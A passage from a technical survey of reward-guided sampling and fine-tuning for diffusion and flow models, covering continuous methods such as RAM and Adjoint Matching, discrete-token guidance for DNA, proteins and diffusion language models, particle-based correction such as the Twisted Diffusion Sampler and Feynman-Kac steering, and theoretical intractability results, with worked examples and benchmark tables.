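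The value of a state is its expected reward minus the penalty for later pushes. RAM's other approximation is to ignore the gradient of the penalty and use the score-function identity to estimate only the gradient of the expected reward. Bergmeister and colleagues show that the result is exact for Gaussian data with a linear reward, but for other cases they show agreement with the correct solution only to first order in the reward's strength. Lee and colleagues describe reward-only estimates from complete rollouts as unbiased, but these estimates omit the same penalty term.

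The quadratic reward in the running example shows the effect. The table gives the average push at t = 0.5, relative to exact guidance:

| Target | At the start of training | When the model generates the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of the original model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Posterior mean of the current model | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| RAM | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Adjoint Matching | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Only Adjoint Matching would leave an already correct model unchanged. Using the current model isn't enough for this, because the reward gradient must also go back through the original model's Jacobians or include the penalty term. If we treat the model's velocity as the matching conditional average, RAM converges to outputs with mean 1.6 and variance 0.43, compared with 2 and 0.33 for the tilted distribution. RAM therefore steers too weakly here, whereas guidance from the original model's posterior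 mean steers too strongly.

Bergmeister and colleagues prove an identity that explains the 2.0 and the 0.5. As the reward's strength rises from zero to lambda, the correct velocity at each noisy state changes at a rate equal to the covariance there between the reward and x_1 - x_0. In the example, this rate falls from 2.0 to 0.5 times the total change, averaging exactly 1. RAM uses only the rate at the end. Tilt Matching, which Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo proposed in 2025, bases its updates on how the velocity changes as the tilt increases, so it can follow the change in small steps.

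Bergmeister and colleagues also built estimators that keep the penalty term. These recovered the tilted distribution in a two-dimensional test, but their targets were noisier than RAM's. They judged these estimators too noisy or too computationally demanding for image models, so RAM omits the term, which shifts the solution but keeps the training signal usable.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and then checked image quality with ImageReward on separate prompts:

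| Method | Training steps | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Flow-GRPO | over 5,000 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| DiffusionNFT | 900 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| RAM | 270 | 0.97 | 1.19 |

RAM reached Flow-GRPO's best score in about one-fiftieth as many steps, with slightly less compute per step. Its image quality is harder to compare with DiffusionNFT's, because only RAM's images used classifier-free guidance. When the reward was legible text, RAM raised the text score from 0.56 to 0.97 but lowered ImageReward from 0.82 to 0.44, so optimizing the reward with RAM can still reduce image quality. RAM also divides rewards by their current spread, which changes the effective lambda during training.

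### Avoiding a ratio of averages

The plug-in estimate is biased with finitely many samples because its gradient is a ratio of two averages, and training on it stores that bias in the weights. Potaptchik and colleagues avoid it by multiplying the exact formula through by its denominator. Let y be an outcome that a Meta Flow Map draws from the original model's posterior at x. The new velocity b is correct exactly when, averaged over y,

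E[exp(lambda r(y)) (b(x) - b_ref(x)) - ((1 - t)/t) grad exp(lambda r(y))] = 0,

with the gradient taken with respect to x. Nothing is divided, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the left-hand side. The training loss treats part of b as a constant so that its average gradient is proportional to this expression.

A two-outcome example shows why this works. Suppose -1 and +1 are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 1 respectively, with lambda = 1. Their reward-weighted average is 0.46. With one sample, the ratio always equals that sample, so a network trained on it learns the unweighted average, 0. A network that outputs m and trains on exp(r(y)) (m - y) stops changing when (m + 1) + e(m - 1) = 0, which gives m = 0.46.

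This estimate keeps the original target, unlike the unbiased estimate that Takakura and colleagues use for Steepest Guidance. The training states can come from noised data, so the method doesn't have to generate outputs with the model being trained.

The disadvantage comes from the weight exp(lambda r). At a given noisy state, the average update is proportional to exp(V_t(x)) times the remaining error, so the model learns slowly at states that rarely lead to good outcomes. In the running example at t = 0.5, it learns about 55 times as fast at a state with D = 2 as at one with D = 0. The updates are also noisy, because the weight has the same large relative variance that made the 1/k rate uninformative for steering in many dimensions. The equation still has the right solution, but training may not reach it in a practical amount of time.

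On the two-dimensional mixture from the earlier steering test, the fine-tuned model had a sliced Wasserstein distance of 0.20 from the correct distribution. Steering with 128 samples per step gave 0.29 without reward gradients and 0.51 with them. On a second distance measure, gradient-free steering did better than fine-tuning, at 0.006 against 0.017. The weights are easiest to manage in two-dimensional data like these.

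Potaptchik and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet model on HPSv2 with lambda set to 10, 25 and 50. Scores from HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore all rose steadily. If HPSv2 is on its usual scale, on which good and mediocre images differ by a few hundredths, a difference of 0.04 at lambda = 50 changes the weight by a factor of only about 7. The results therefore don't show how training would behave with a stronger reward. They also don't show whether the images follow the tilted distribution.

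### Generating the weight changes for each prompt

Fine-tuning applies the same weight changes to every prompt. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) instead trains a second network, a hypernetwork, that takes the prompt, the noisy state and the time, and outputs small low-rank changes to the image model's weights. It can do this at every step, at a few key steps, or once at the start. Generation needs no reward gradient, although each call to the hypernetwork adds some computation.

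Xie and colleagues considered having the network output the guidance, which is the gradient of the reward at the posterior mean, but judged that the network would have to be as complex as the image model. They instead adapt the weights to each prompt. Applying the guidance this way takes less computation, but it doesn't correct the bias from scoring an average outcome. Training also includes human preference data to limit reward hacking. These data can keep the images closer to what people like, but they add another target, so the result differs from sampling the tilted distribution.

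## Approximations for text, proteins and other discrete outputs

The gradients in the previous sections assume that an output can change slightly. A pixel can become a little brighter, but a position in a DNA sequence holds A, C, G or T, with nothing in between. A reward function gives each discrete sequence a value but has no derivative with respect to a token (a single letter, amino acid or piece of a word).

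Discrete diffusion starts from a sequence of random tokens and replaces them step by step. The common masked version starts from placeholders called masks instead. At each step, a network takes the partly finished sequence as input and outputs a probability for every possible token at every unfinished position.

### Exact guidance as a ratio

In continuous time, a discrete sampler stays at a sequence x for a random period and then jumps to a neighbour x', which differs from x in one position. The network sets the rate of each jump. Exact guidance multiplies that rate by a ratio of exponentiated values:

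guided rate(x → x') = rate(x → x') × exp(V_t(x') - V_t(x))

A jump that raises the value by 1 becomes e times as frequent. The formula needs no derivative. *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) derives it from Bayes' rule, for generating sequences with a required property. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula from a control problem with a KL penalty.

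If a step could change any number of positions at once, the sampler would have to compare S^D sequences, where D is the length and S is the number of possible tokens. Nisonoff and colleagues avoid this because, in continuous time, two positions never change at the same instant. The sampler then needs the value of the current sequence and of each neighbour:

D × (S - 1) + 1 evaluations per step

Exact guidance evaluates the value function on the current sequence and on every sequence that differs from it at one position. This takes 601 evaluations for 200 letters of DNA, and about 6.4 million for a text of 128 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Nisonoff and colleagues approximate the value function with a network trained on noisy sequences.

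They also raise the ratio to a power gamma to strengthen the steering. When gamma is not 1, the guidance toward the correspondingly stronger tilt is no longer exact, because raising an average to a power is different from averaging the powers.

### A Taylor estimate from one gradient

A neural network that scores sequences takes each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere. The network would also accept numbers in between, so it has a gradient even though the data don't. Nisonoff and colleagues use this gradient to estimate all the ratios at once:

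V_t(x') - V_t(x) ≈ (x' - x) · grad V_t(x)

One forward and one backward pass replace the 601 evaluations. They call this Taylor-approximated guidance (TAG).

The estimate uses the slope at one token to extrapolate all the way to another. Suppose two tokens are encoded as u = 0 and u = 1, and the log-value is u^2. The slope, 2u, is 0 at the first token and 2 at the second.

| Jump | True change in log-value | Taylor estimate | Correct rate multiplier | Taylor multiplier |
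|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +1 | 0 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 0 | -1 | -2 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The sampler receives no guidance toward the better token when it is at token 0, and the difference it estimates from token 1 is twice the true difference.

A network that computed u instead of u^2 would give each token the same score as u^2 does, and its Taylor estimate would be exact. Adding any multiple of u(1 - u) to the network's output leaves both scores unchanged but changes the slopes. Training on real tokens therefore doesn't determine the slopes, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how the network interpolates between tokens.

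In practice, the interpolation is often good enough. Nisonoff and colleagues compared TAG with exact guidance on three tasks. For 500-letter DNA sequences and eight cell types, the two performed about equally. For small molecules with a required number of rings or a required solubility in fat, exact guidance was as good or better. For eight proteins steered toward stability, exact guidance matched or beat every other method on seven. TAG did best on the eighth, perhaps because the value network was inaccurate there and exact guidance followed its errors more closely.

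Wang and colleagues found much weaker results with the same Taylor formula. On a protein task, it raised the success rate only from 34.4% to 34.7%. They suspect the Taylor approximation is the cause, but their version also replaced the trained value network with the reward of the predicted clean sequence. That prediction is a table of probabilities, the discrete equivalent of a blurry posterior mean. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, blame this substitution. Nisonoff and colleagues' success on proteins supports that explanation, although the two protein experiments used different test proteins and predictors.

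### Soft tokens

The Gumbel-softmax makes the sampling itself differentiable. To draw a token exactly, a sampler can add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and pick the largest total. The Gumbel-softmax replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax at temperature tau, which returns a mixture:

weight of token k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/tau) / (the same summed over all tokens)

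If the totals for two tokens differ by 1, the token with the larger total gets a weight of 0.73 at temperature tau = 1 and 0.99995 at tau = 0.1. A low temperature therefore gives almost real tokens, but the derivative of their weights with respect to the probabilities is near zero for most draws and very large for the few near-ties. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, but for mixtures of tokens rather than real sequences.

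Wang and colleagues' method, DRAKES, uses soft tokens for fine-tuning. It runs the sampler with mixtures of tokens in place of single tokens, scores the result, subtracts a KL penalty and backpropagates into the model's weights. The penalty makes the tilted distribution the target, but training is approximate because it uses mixtures and a truncated gradient.

Truncation had a large effect on DNA design. With gradients through 25, 50 and 75 of the 128 steps, the predicted activity of the sequences was 6.17, 5.61 and 4.61, respectively. The correlation between their counts of three-letter fragments and those of highly active natural sequences was 0.57, 0.89 and 0.24. Wang and colleagues chose 50 steps, which gave somewhat lower predicted activity than 25 steps but much more natural sequences.

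### Hard tokens with soft derivatives

A reward model trained on real sequences may score mixtures of tokens badly. The straight-through estimator gives the reward model real tokens but computes the gradient as though the input had been the mixture. DRAKES does this at the last generation step, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved fine-tuning because the reward model received the kind of input it was trained on.

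The score is now correct, but the derivative is still the reward's slope at the sampled token. Let the output be a single token u, either 0 or 1, with reward u^2, and let p be the probability of token 1. The expected reward is p, so its true derivative with respect to p is 1. Straight-through differentiation gives 0 when the sampler draws token 0 and 2 when it draws token 1, for an average of 2p. Differentiating the reward at the average token, u = p, also gives 2p. At p = 0.1, where the better token is unlikely and an accurate gradient matters most, both methods give 0.2 on average, one fifth of the true derivative.

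Dou and colleagues use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax to steer without training. Their method, GILC, draws complete sequences from the network's probability table, differentiates the reward with respect to the logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities) and adds the scaled gradient to the logits. It leaves out the network's Jacobian, whose largest and smallest singular values differed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 in their DNA model.

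GILC draws the token at each position independently, so these sequences aren't correct posterior samples, even though they are made of real tokens. If the only possible endings are AA and GG, equally likely, half of its samples will end in AG or GA. GILC also targets the expected reward, so it ignores how much the reward varies. Even so, Dou and colleagues found that averaging the rewards of sampled sequences estimated the expected reward much better than scoring the probability table did. The error shrank as the number of samples rose from 5 to 50.

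A second version of GILC uses only reward values and the score-function identity. In the two-token example, its basic form gives the correct derivative of 1 on average, because it compares the tokens themselves. In tests, this second version did better than the differentiating version on all six properties of small molecules, but worse on DNA and protein stability. The molecules have few atoms, which suits an estimate from reward values alone.

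### Reward and naturalness

The DNA benchmark uses sequences of 200 letters that should switch on a gene in liver cells. One network guides the sampler, and another, trained on different data, predicts the activity of the generated sequences. A third network, which no method uses for guidance, predicts whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell. The last column shows the approximate log-probability of the sequences under the original generator.

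| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 1.5% | -261 |
| Taylor guidance on the predicted sequence | 3.30 | 0.0% | -266 |
| DRAKES without the KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | -281 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | -264 |
| GILC, as Dou and colleagues report it | 7.04 | 95.2% | -267 |
| GILC, as Kim reproduced it | 6.21 | 83.8% | -279 |

The last row comes from *VGAS* (Kim, 2026). Choosing every letter uniformly at random would give any particular sequence a log-probability of -277. Typical outputs from unpenalised DRAKES, and from Kim's run of GILC, are therefore less likely under the generator than under uniform guessing. Taylor guidance raised the predicted activity but produced no accessible DNA, so the activity score alone would have been misleading.

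The protein benchmark asks for a sequence that folds into a given shape and is also stable:

| Method | Predicted stable | Folds correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.6% | 90.9% | 34.4% |
| DRAKES without the KL penalty | 100.0% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| DRAKES | 86.4% | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| GILC, as Dou and colleagues report it | 97.9% | 84.3% | 82.4% |
| GILC, as Kim reproduced it | 77.0% | 89.2% | 67.5% |

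Without the KL penalty, every protein was predicted to be stable, but two-thirds no longer folded into the right shape, so training did not improve the combined measure. Whether GILC beats DRAKES depends on whose GILC run is used. The two GILC runs differ by more than the two methods do in Dou and colleagues' own comparison.

Kim's method, VGAS, reduces the random error in GILC's gradient by averaging the softmax derivative for each sampled token over many noise draws that would have produced the same token. This averaging raised DNA activity from 6.21 to 6.35, but it can't remove the bias of using a slope between tokens. Most of the further improvement, to 7.33, came from resampling among several partly generated sequences.

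### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens. A reward model for text is usually a language model too, and it first converts each token to a vector, called an embedding. A guided sampler can therefore give it, at each masked position, an average of the possible tokens' embeddings weighted by their probabilities. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely, the average is a vector that matches neither word and that the reward model was never trained on.

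In *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues (2025) use a straight-through approach instead. Their method, APS, scores real tokens but passes the gradient to every entry in the probability table, so tokens that the sampler didn't draw can also become more likely. They give up convergence to the correct distribution so that the method works on large models. They tested it on image restoration and on a language model with 7 billion parameters.

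Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, combine the two inputs. Their method, EntRGi, gives the reward model

(1 - w) × average embedding + w × embedding of a sampled token,

where w is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position divided by its maximum. A confident prediction has low entropy, so its average is already close to a real token and the method uses mostly the average. An uncertain prediction gets more of the sampled token.

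They argue that this keeps the input near a real token and reduces the mismatch between the point where the reward is evaluated and the point where the gradient applies. Their argument bounds only distances between embeddings, so relating those distances to gradient quality requires an assumption about the reward model. In the two-token example, the blend has the same average gradient, 2p, as either input alone and differs only in its random error. Early in generation, the entropy is often between 4 and 6 out of a maximum of about 11. The weight w is then only about 0.4 to 0.5, so the reward model still receives mixtures at many uncertain positions.

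Tejaswi and colleagues steered Dream-7B, an open diffusion language model, with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows results on RM-Bench, a set of prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each method generated four answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. A separate language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5. The sampling temperature controls how varied the answers are.

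| Input used for guidance | Reward, temperature 0.1 | Reward, temperature 0.7 | Judge, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance (best of four) | 3.05 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Average embedding | 3.33 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| Sampled token (APS) | 4.72 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| Entropy-weighted blend (EntRGi) | 4.90 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

At the low temperature, sampled tokens worked much better than averages, which is consistent with the concern about unfamiliar inputs. At the higher temperature, averages worked better, on this benchmark and on two others. A reward model can therefore give useful gradients on mixtures that were absent from its training data. Low temperature also puts best-of-four at a disadvantage, because its four answers are nearly identical. At 0.7, the methods performed almost equally according to the judge.

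Stronger optimisation worsened the disagreement between reward and judge. EntRGi can take several gradient steps for each generation step. Three or four generally improved both scores, but beyond four the judge's score collapsed, which Tejaswi and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation. They also fine-tuned models on answers those models had generated with guidance. For the same number of training steps, this achieved up to 0.90 more reward than a standard reinforcement-learning method, but it was faster in running time in only one of four settings.

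Guidance can also make neighbouring words inconsistent. To save time, diffusion language models often fill in several positions at once, sampling each token independently. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) examined the two positions where the model was most confident at each step, and counted a conflict when choosing one token made the other much less likely. Guidance raised the average number of conflicts per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one conflict from 58% to 90%. In one example, a parallel sampler correctly calculated the length of a line segment without guidance, but made an arithmetic error with guidance.

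Their remedy, FastGuide, computes the reward gradient once for up to eight positions, then fills them one at a time and updates the language model's predictions after each. It postpones any token whose probability falls below one half. Reusing the gradient does little harm because FastGuide first fills the positions where the model is already confident, and the gradient barely changes the probabilities there.

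On JudgeBench, a set of difficult prompts, Thaker and colleagues measured the following for Dream-7B:

| Method | Reward | Judge | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, unguided | 1.52 | 3.97 | 10.8 |
| EntRGi, one token at a time | 2.53 | 4.05 | 37.3 |
| EntRGi with FastGuide | 2.08 | 4.02 | 9.6 |

FastGuide kept about half of the reward gained by full guidance and took slightly less time than best-of-four. Across three benchmarks and two language models, it always earned higher rewards than best-of-four, but the judge's scores for the two methods never differed by more than 0.05. Most of the extra reward therefore reflects features that don't raise the judge's scores.

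## Correcting an approximate gradient by reweighting and search

A sampler can follow a biased gradient and still sample from the tilted distribution if it corrects for how the gradient changed the probability of each path. It runs many samples in parallel, called particles, and gives lower weights to those whose paths the gradient made too common and higher weights to those whose paths it made too rare. Sabour and colleagues corrected flow-map guidance this way, and the same correction works for the posterior-mean gradient.

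### One step of the Twisted Diffusion Sampler

At every generation step, sequential Monte Carlo proposes a next state for each particle, computes the particle's weight, and resamples the particles according to their weights. *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe et al., 2023) introduced the best-known version for diffusion models, the Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS).

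TDS estimates the value function by scoring the posterior mean, U_t(x) = lambda r(D_t(x)), and uses the gradient of U_t to propose the next state. Let p(x' | x) be the unguided model's probability density for a step from x to x', and q(x' | x) the density with the push. The weight for the step is

w = p(x' | x) / q(x' | x) × exp(U(x') - U(x)).

The first factor corrects for the push. If the push moves the centre of a step by one standard deviation of the step's noise, a particle that lands on the pushed centre gets a factor of e^(-0.5) = 0.61, and one that lands on the original centre gets 1.65. The second factor gives more weight to particles whose predicted reward has risen.

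Now multiply the weights along a whole path. Each intermediate U appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The starting value is the same for every particle, because the posterior mean at pure noise is the average of the data. At the end, the posterior mean is the output itself, so U_1(x_1) = lambda r(x_1), and the total weight is proportional to

(probability of the path without the push / probability with it) × exp(lambda r(x_1)).

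This is the correct weight for the tilted distribution, however bad the intermediate estimates were. The cancellation still holds after resampling. If U is four times too high for a state, resampling makes about four times too many copies of it, but the same overestimate later divides each copy's weight by four.

The cancellation holds only on average, so the method needs many particles. If U is too low at a state and resampling drops every particle near it, later weights cannot restore them. Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted particles converge to the correct distribution as their number K grows. In a two-dimensional test, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/K, while the error of gradient guidance without weights did not change with K. With the exact value function and exact proposals, all weights would be equal and one particle would be enough. With one particle and the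 posterior-mean estimate, TDS is ordinary posterior-mean guidance.

### How many particles count

The usual measure of uneven weights is the effective sample size,

ESS = (sum of w_i)^2 / (sum of w_i^2).

The ESS equals the number of particles, K, when all weights are equal. With 100 particles, one of weight 0.9 and the rest sharing 0.1, the sum of squared weights is about 0.81 and the ESS is 1.2. Resampling would then replace the 100 particles with roughly 90 copies of the heaviest one and a few others. *SteeringTTA* (2025) uses the common rule of resampling only when the ESS drops below half the number of particles. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) follows resampling with random moves that spread the copies out again while leaving the current target distribution unchanged. A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so copies of a particle stay identical.

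The running example, with data N(0, 1), reward -(x_1 - 3)^2 and lambda = 1, shows how the proposal affects the weights. The table assumes memoryless noise, small steps and no resampling. The last column gives the ESS per 100 particles when the total number of particles is very large.

| Proposal | KL divergence of the target from the proposal | ESS per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 2.2 | 6.8 |
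| Posterior-mean push | 2.8 | below 0.001 |
| Half the posterior-mean push | 0.19 | 67 |
| Exact guidance | 0 | 100 |

The full posterior-mean push is a worse proposal than no push. It moves nearly every particle too far, so most of the weight belongs to extremely rare particles whose noise canceled the excess. A run of 100 particles would almost never contain one, and its measured ESS would be much too high. Halving the push fixes most of the problem here, which suggests tuning guidance differently when reweighting will correct it.

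Correction gets harder as the dimension grows. With ten independent directions like this one, even the half-strength push leaves an ESS of about 2 per 100. Wu and colleagues note that the number of unguided particles required grows exponentially with the KL divergence. In ten directions that divergence is 22, and e^22 is about 4 billion. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) reports that, across the sciences, the ESS falls quickly as paths get longer and states get larger, and particle filters collapse in high-dimensional systems.

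### Feynman-Kac steering

Particle methods don't need a reward gradient, so they also work for the many rewards that have none. If the proposals come from the unguided model, the first factor in the TDS weight is 1 and only the change in predicted reward remains. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) generalises this to Feynman-Kac (FK) steering. The user can choose any intermediate weights, called potentials, whose product along a path equals exp(lambda r(x_1)). One choice uses the increase in predicted reward since the last resampling. Another uses the highest predicted reward so far and divides out the excess at the end. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow models.

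FK steering doesn't use the reward gradient, but it usually still uses the posterior mean to score unfinished outputs. In the example with data at -1 and +1 and the reward -(x^2 - 1)^2, every finished output has a reward of 0. But a particle with posterior mean 0 gets a predicted reward of -1, and one with posterior mean 0.9 gets -0.04. At lambda = 10, the second has about 15,000 times the weight of the first, so resampling removes nearly all the particles that are about equally likely to end at -1 or +1. With few particles, early resampling can therefore determine the outcome using scores that Jain and colleagues found to be close to random at high noise.

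Singhal and colleagues resampled at only a few of 100 steps, which saves computation and gives the particles time to separate. They steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward and reported the highest-reward particle:

| Method | GenEval accuracy | ImageReward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.44 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Reward gradient, one particle | 0.45 | 0.67 | 20 |
| FK steering, four particles | 0.54 | 0.90 | 8.1 |
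| FK steering with reward gradient, four particles | 0.56 | 1.29 | 55 |

Four particles without gradients outperformed one particle with gradients and took less than half the time. Most of the gain in GenEval accuracy came from having four images to choose from, since the best of four independent images scored 0.52. On three other Stable Diffusion models, FK steering beat best-of-four by 0.003 to 0.014.

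These runs were closer to a search for good images than to sampling from the tilted distribution. Lambda was 10, so a particle with a predicted reward 0.5 higher than another's got 148 times the weight, and resampling four particles would often leave only copies of one. The potential based on the highest reward so far gave the best GenEval scores, but its particles were less varied than those from the potential based on increases in reward.

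For text, the advantage of FK steering over independent sampling depended on the reward. With a simple word-statistics reward on a masked language model, four FK particles reached a perplexity of 40.3 (lower means more fluent text), compared with 45.9 for the best of eight independent samples. With a grammar classifier as the reward, the best of eight did slightly better. FK steering helped most when the desired property was rare. To test for harmful behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered the same model toward toxic text, and eight particles raised the rate of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%.

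### What larger particle counts bring

Wu and colleagues used TDS to steer a generator of handwritten digits toward a chosen digit. Classification accuracy rose with the number of particles and was nearly perfect at 64, although the same classifier guided the sampler and measured the accuracy. TDS did about as well without the intermediate resampling, so most of the benefit on this task came from the proposal and the final weights.

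They then used TDS, with eight particles and a general protein model, to design proteins around a fixed functional fragment. TDS had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 problems, and RFdiffusion, a model trained for this task, had the higher rate on another 11. TDS did better on most of the proteins shorter than 100 residues and worse on most of the longer ones. It also had to average over up to 100,000 combinations of position and rotation for the fragment, and in a test on one problem it never succeeded unless it averaged over both.

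Computation grows in proportion to K, and each TDS particle also needs a backward pass through the network. More recent methods are therefore designed to use each particle more efficiently. Jain and colleagues' Diffusion Tree Sampling reuses the rewards of finished outputs to correct its estimates for earlier states, and it matched the best competing method's image quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. A better value estimate can also make up for having fewer particles, as Potaptchik and colleagues found when they compared a Meta Flow Map with TDS.

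### What no algorithm can do in general

Better engineering can't remove this cost in every case. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, prove that some inverse problems defeat every fast algorithm, under the following conditions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't invert quickly on typical inputs, and most of cryptography depends on them.
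- The measurement is linear with Gaussian noise, and the number of measured values is at most half the dimension d. The noise is small, with a standard deviation of order 1/(log d)^2.
- A network of reasonable size can approximate the model's score at every relevant noise level, so unguided generation is provably fast.

For some distributions that meet these conditions, even approximate sampling takes longer than any fixed power of d. The proof builds data from a random bit string s and the output f(s) of a one-way function. The measurement reveals f(s), so any sampler that produces a plausible original has to find a matching s, which means inverting f. Gupta and colleagues encode f(s) in fine detail that disappears at high noise, which keeps the score easy for a network to represent.

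TDS therefore needs more than polynomially many particles on these problems. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the running time is exponential in the number of measured values. In that case, generating unguided outputs and keeping only those that fit the measurement is close to the best possible method.

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, ask which rewards cause the difficulty. They assume exact scores and data within a bounded region. Linear rewards turn out to be easy. For r(x_1) = c · x_1, completing the square shows that the reward-weighted average outcome is the ordinary posterior mean at a shifted state:

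m = D_t(x + lambda ((1 - t)^2 / t) c)

Exact guidance then takes one network call, with no Jacobian and no rollouts. But the shift is large early on. With lambda c = 1 in one dimension, it is 8.1 at t = 0.1, where typical noisy states have a size of about 1. Training includes almost no inputs shifted this far, and the proof doesn't cover the trained network's errors.

A negative quadratic reward can be intractable even if it depends on a single direction. In one example, the data x are uniform over vectors of +1s and -1s, and the reward is -(w · x)^2 times a positive constant, where w is a list of whole numbers. An output gets the highest possible reward, zero, when its signs split the list into two groups with equal sums, as 3 = 1 + 2 does for the list 3, 1, 2. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard, so a fast sampler would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.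 The hard lists contain exponentially large numbers, which correspond to an exponentially strong reward. Moitra and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule out a sampler whose running time grows with the reward's strength, though they think one is unlikely.

In a second paper, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend the tractable class. If the reward is a convex function of a few linear combinations of the output, they combine its tangent planes into a smooth function that is never below it. Tilting by this upper bound gives a mixture of linear tilts, which the sampler can draw from quickly. The bound is only a rough fit to the reward, so the sampler then rejects some draws to correct the difference. The results for the tilted distribution are:

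| Reward | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Linear | Fast |
| Convex, including positive quadratic, in a few directions | Fast, but time grows exponentially with the number of directions |
| Positive quadratic in many directions | Intractable |
| Negative quadratic in one direction | Intractable if the coefficients can be exponentially large |

Rewards that peak at a target, such as the running example and the fit to a measurement, belong to the last class. They become tractable if the objective measures closeness to the model by how far outputs move (Wasserstein distance) instead of by KL divergence. The solution then moves each ordinary output x to the point y that maximises r(y) - (y - x)^2 / lambda. In the running example, this gives y = (x + 3)/2, so the outputs have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. But the moved outputs may not resemble the data. If the data are at -1 and +1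 and the reward rises linearly from 0 to 1 between them, lambda = 1 moves the outputs to -0.75 and 1.25, neither of which the original model would generate.

These theorems rule out a fast method with a guarantee for every model and every reward, but they don't show that steering an image generator is hard. The proofs hide a cryptographic puzzle in the data or an arithmetic problem in the reward, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution isn't very "nice" and that practical methods seem to do a decent job. Real photographs may have structure that makes sampling easier, but nobody has identified a property of photographs that guarantees this. The positive results don't cover learned preference models either, because those models aren't linear or convex.

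### Spending a little computation on the error

Several recent methods keep the particles but make their weights less uneven. *DriftLite* (2025) transfers part of the correction from the weights to the push. At each step it solves a small linear system for the extra push that most reduces the variance of the weights. This needs no training, and it stabilised the ESS on Gaussian mixtures, molecular systems and protein–drug complexes. *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also chooses its corrections to keep the ESS high, but found that with eight particles one extreme value can dominate that choice. It therefore limits the most extreme terms, which makes the weights steadier but no longer exact.

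Another option is to steer less. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) sets lambda for each prompt to the smallest value that reaches a chosen average reward. The resulting tilt is the closest to the original model in KL divergence among all distributions with at least that average reward. In the running example, accepting an average reward of -2 instead of -1.33 lowers lambda from 1 to 0.69 and raises the unguided ESS from 6.8 to 12 per 100.

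Yu and colleagues do without particles and correct the gradient only where they expect it to be worst, which is where several rewards push in different directions. Their conflict-aware guidance is

push = (1 - w) × posterior-mean push + w × learned push.

To compute the weight w, the method takes one minus the average cosine similarity between the rewards' gradients and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, the value is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction, 1 when two are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The learned push is the gradient of a small network that predicts the final reward from a noisy state. The network trains on deterministic runs of the guided sampler, using only the states where the rewards' gradients conflict.

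Since each state leads to a single endpoint, the network learns the reward at that endpoint and not an exponential average over the posterior. Its gradient therefore isn't exact guidance, even with perfect training. It still improved the results considerably. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with two conflicting classifiers, Yu and colleagues measured how much of the output stayed on the correct distribution:

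| Method | Coverage, conflicting rewards | Coverage, agreeing rewards | Milliseconds per sample (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-mean type of guidance | 71.7% | 89.0% | 0.37 |
| Conflict-aware guidance | 93.8% | 88.7% | 1.65 |
| GLASS Flows with FK steering, 16 particles | 90.8% | 88.6% | 299 |

The correction helped only where the gradients conflicted, as intended. In a robot task that requires placing one cube precisely on another, it raised success from 9% to 61% and added about 10% to the time per sample. The particle method took more than twice as long and succeeded 24% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute its failures to its high sampling variance.

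Maze planning gave the opposite ranking. The particle method reached the goal in every run, compared with 36% to 79% for conflict-aware guidance, but it took 533 milliseconds per plan instead of 168. The learned correction also needed about ten minutes of training before its first use in the maze. The particle method works with a new reward immediately, so it is more practical when the reward changes often and a slower sampler is acceptable.
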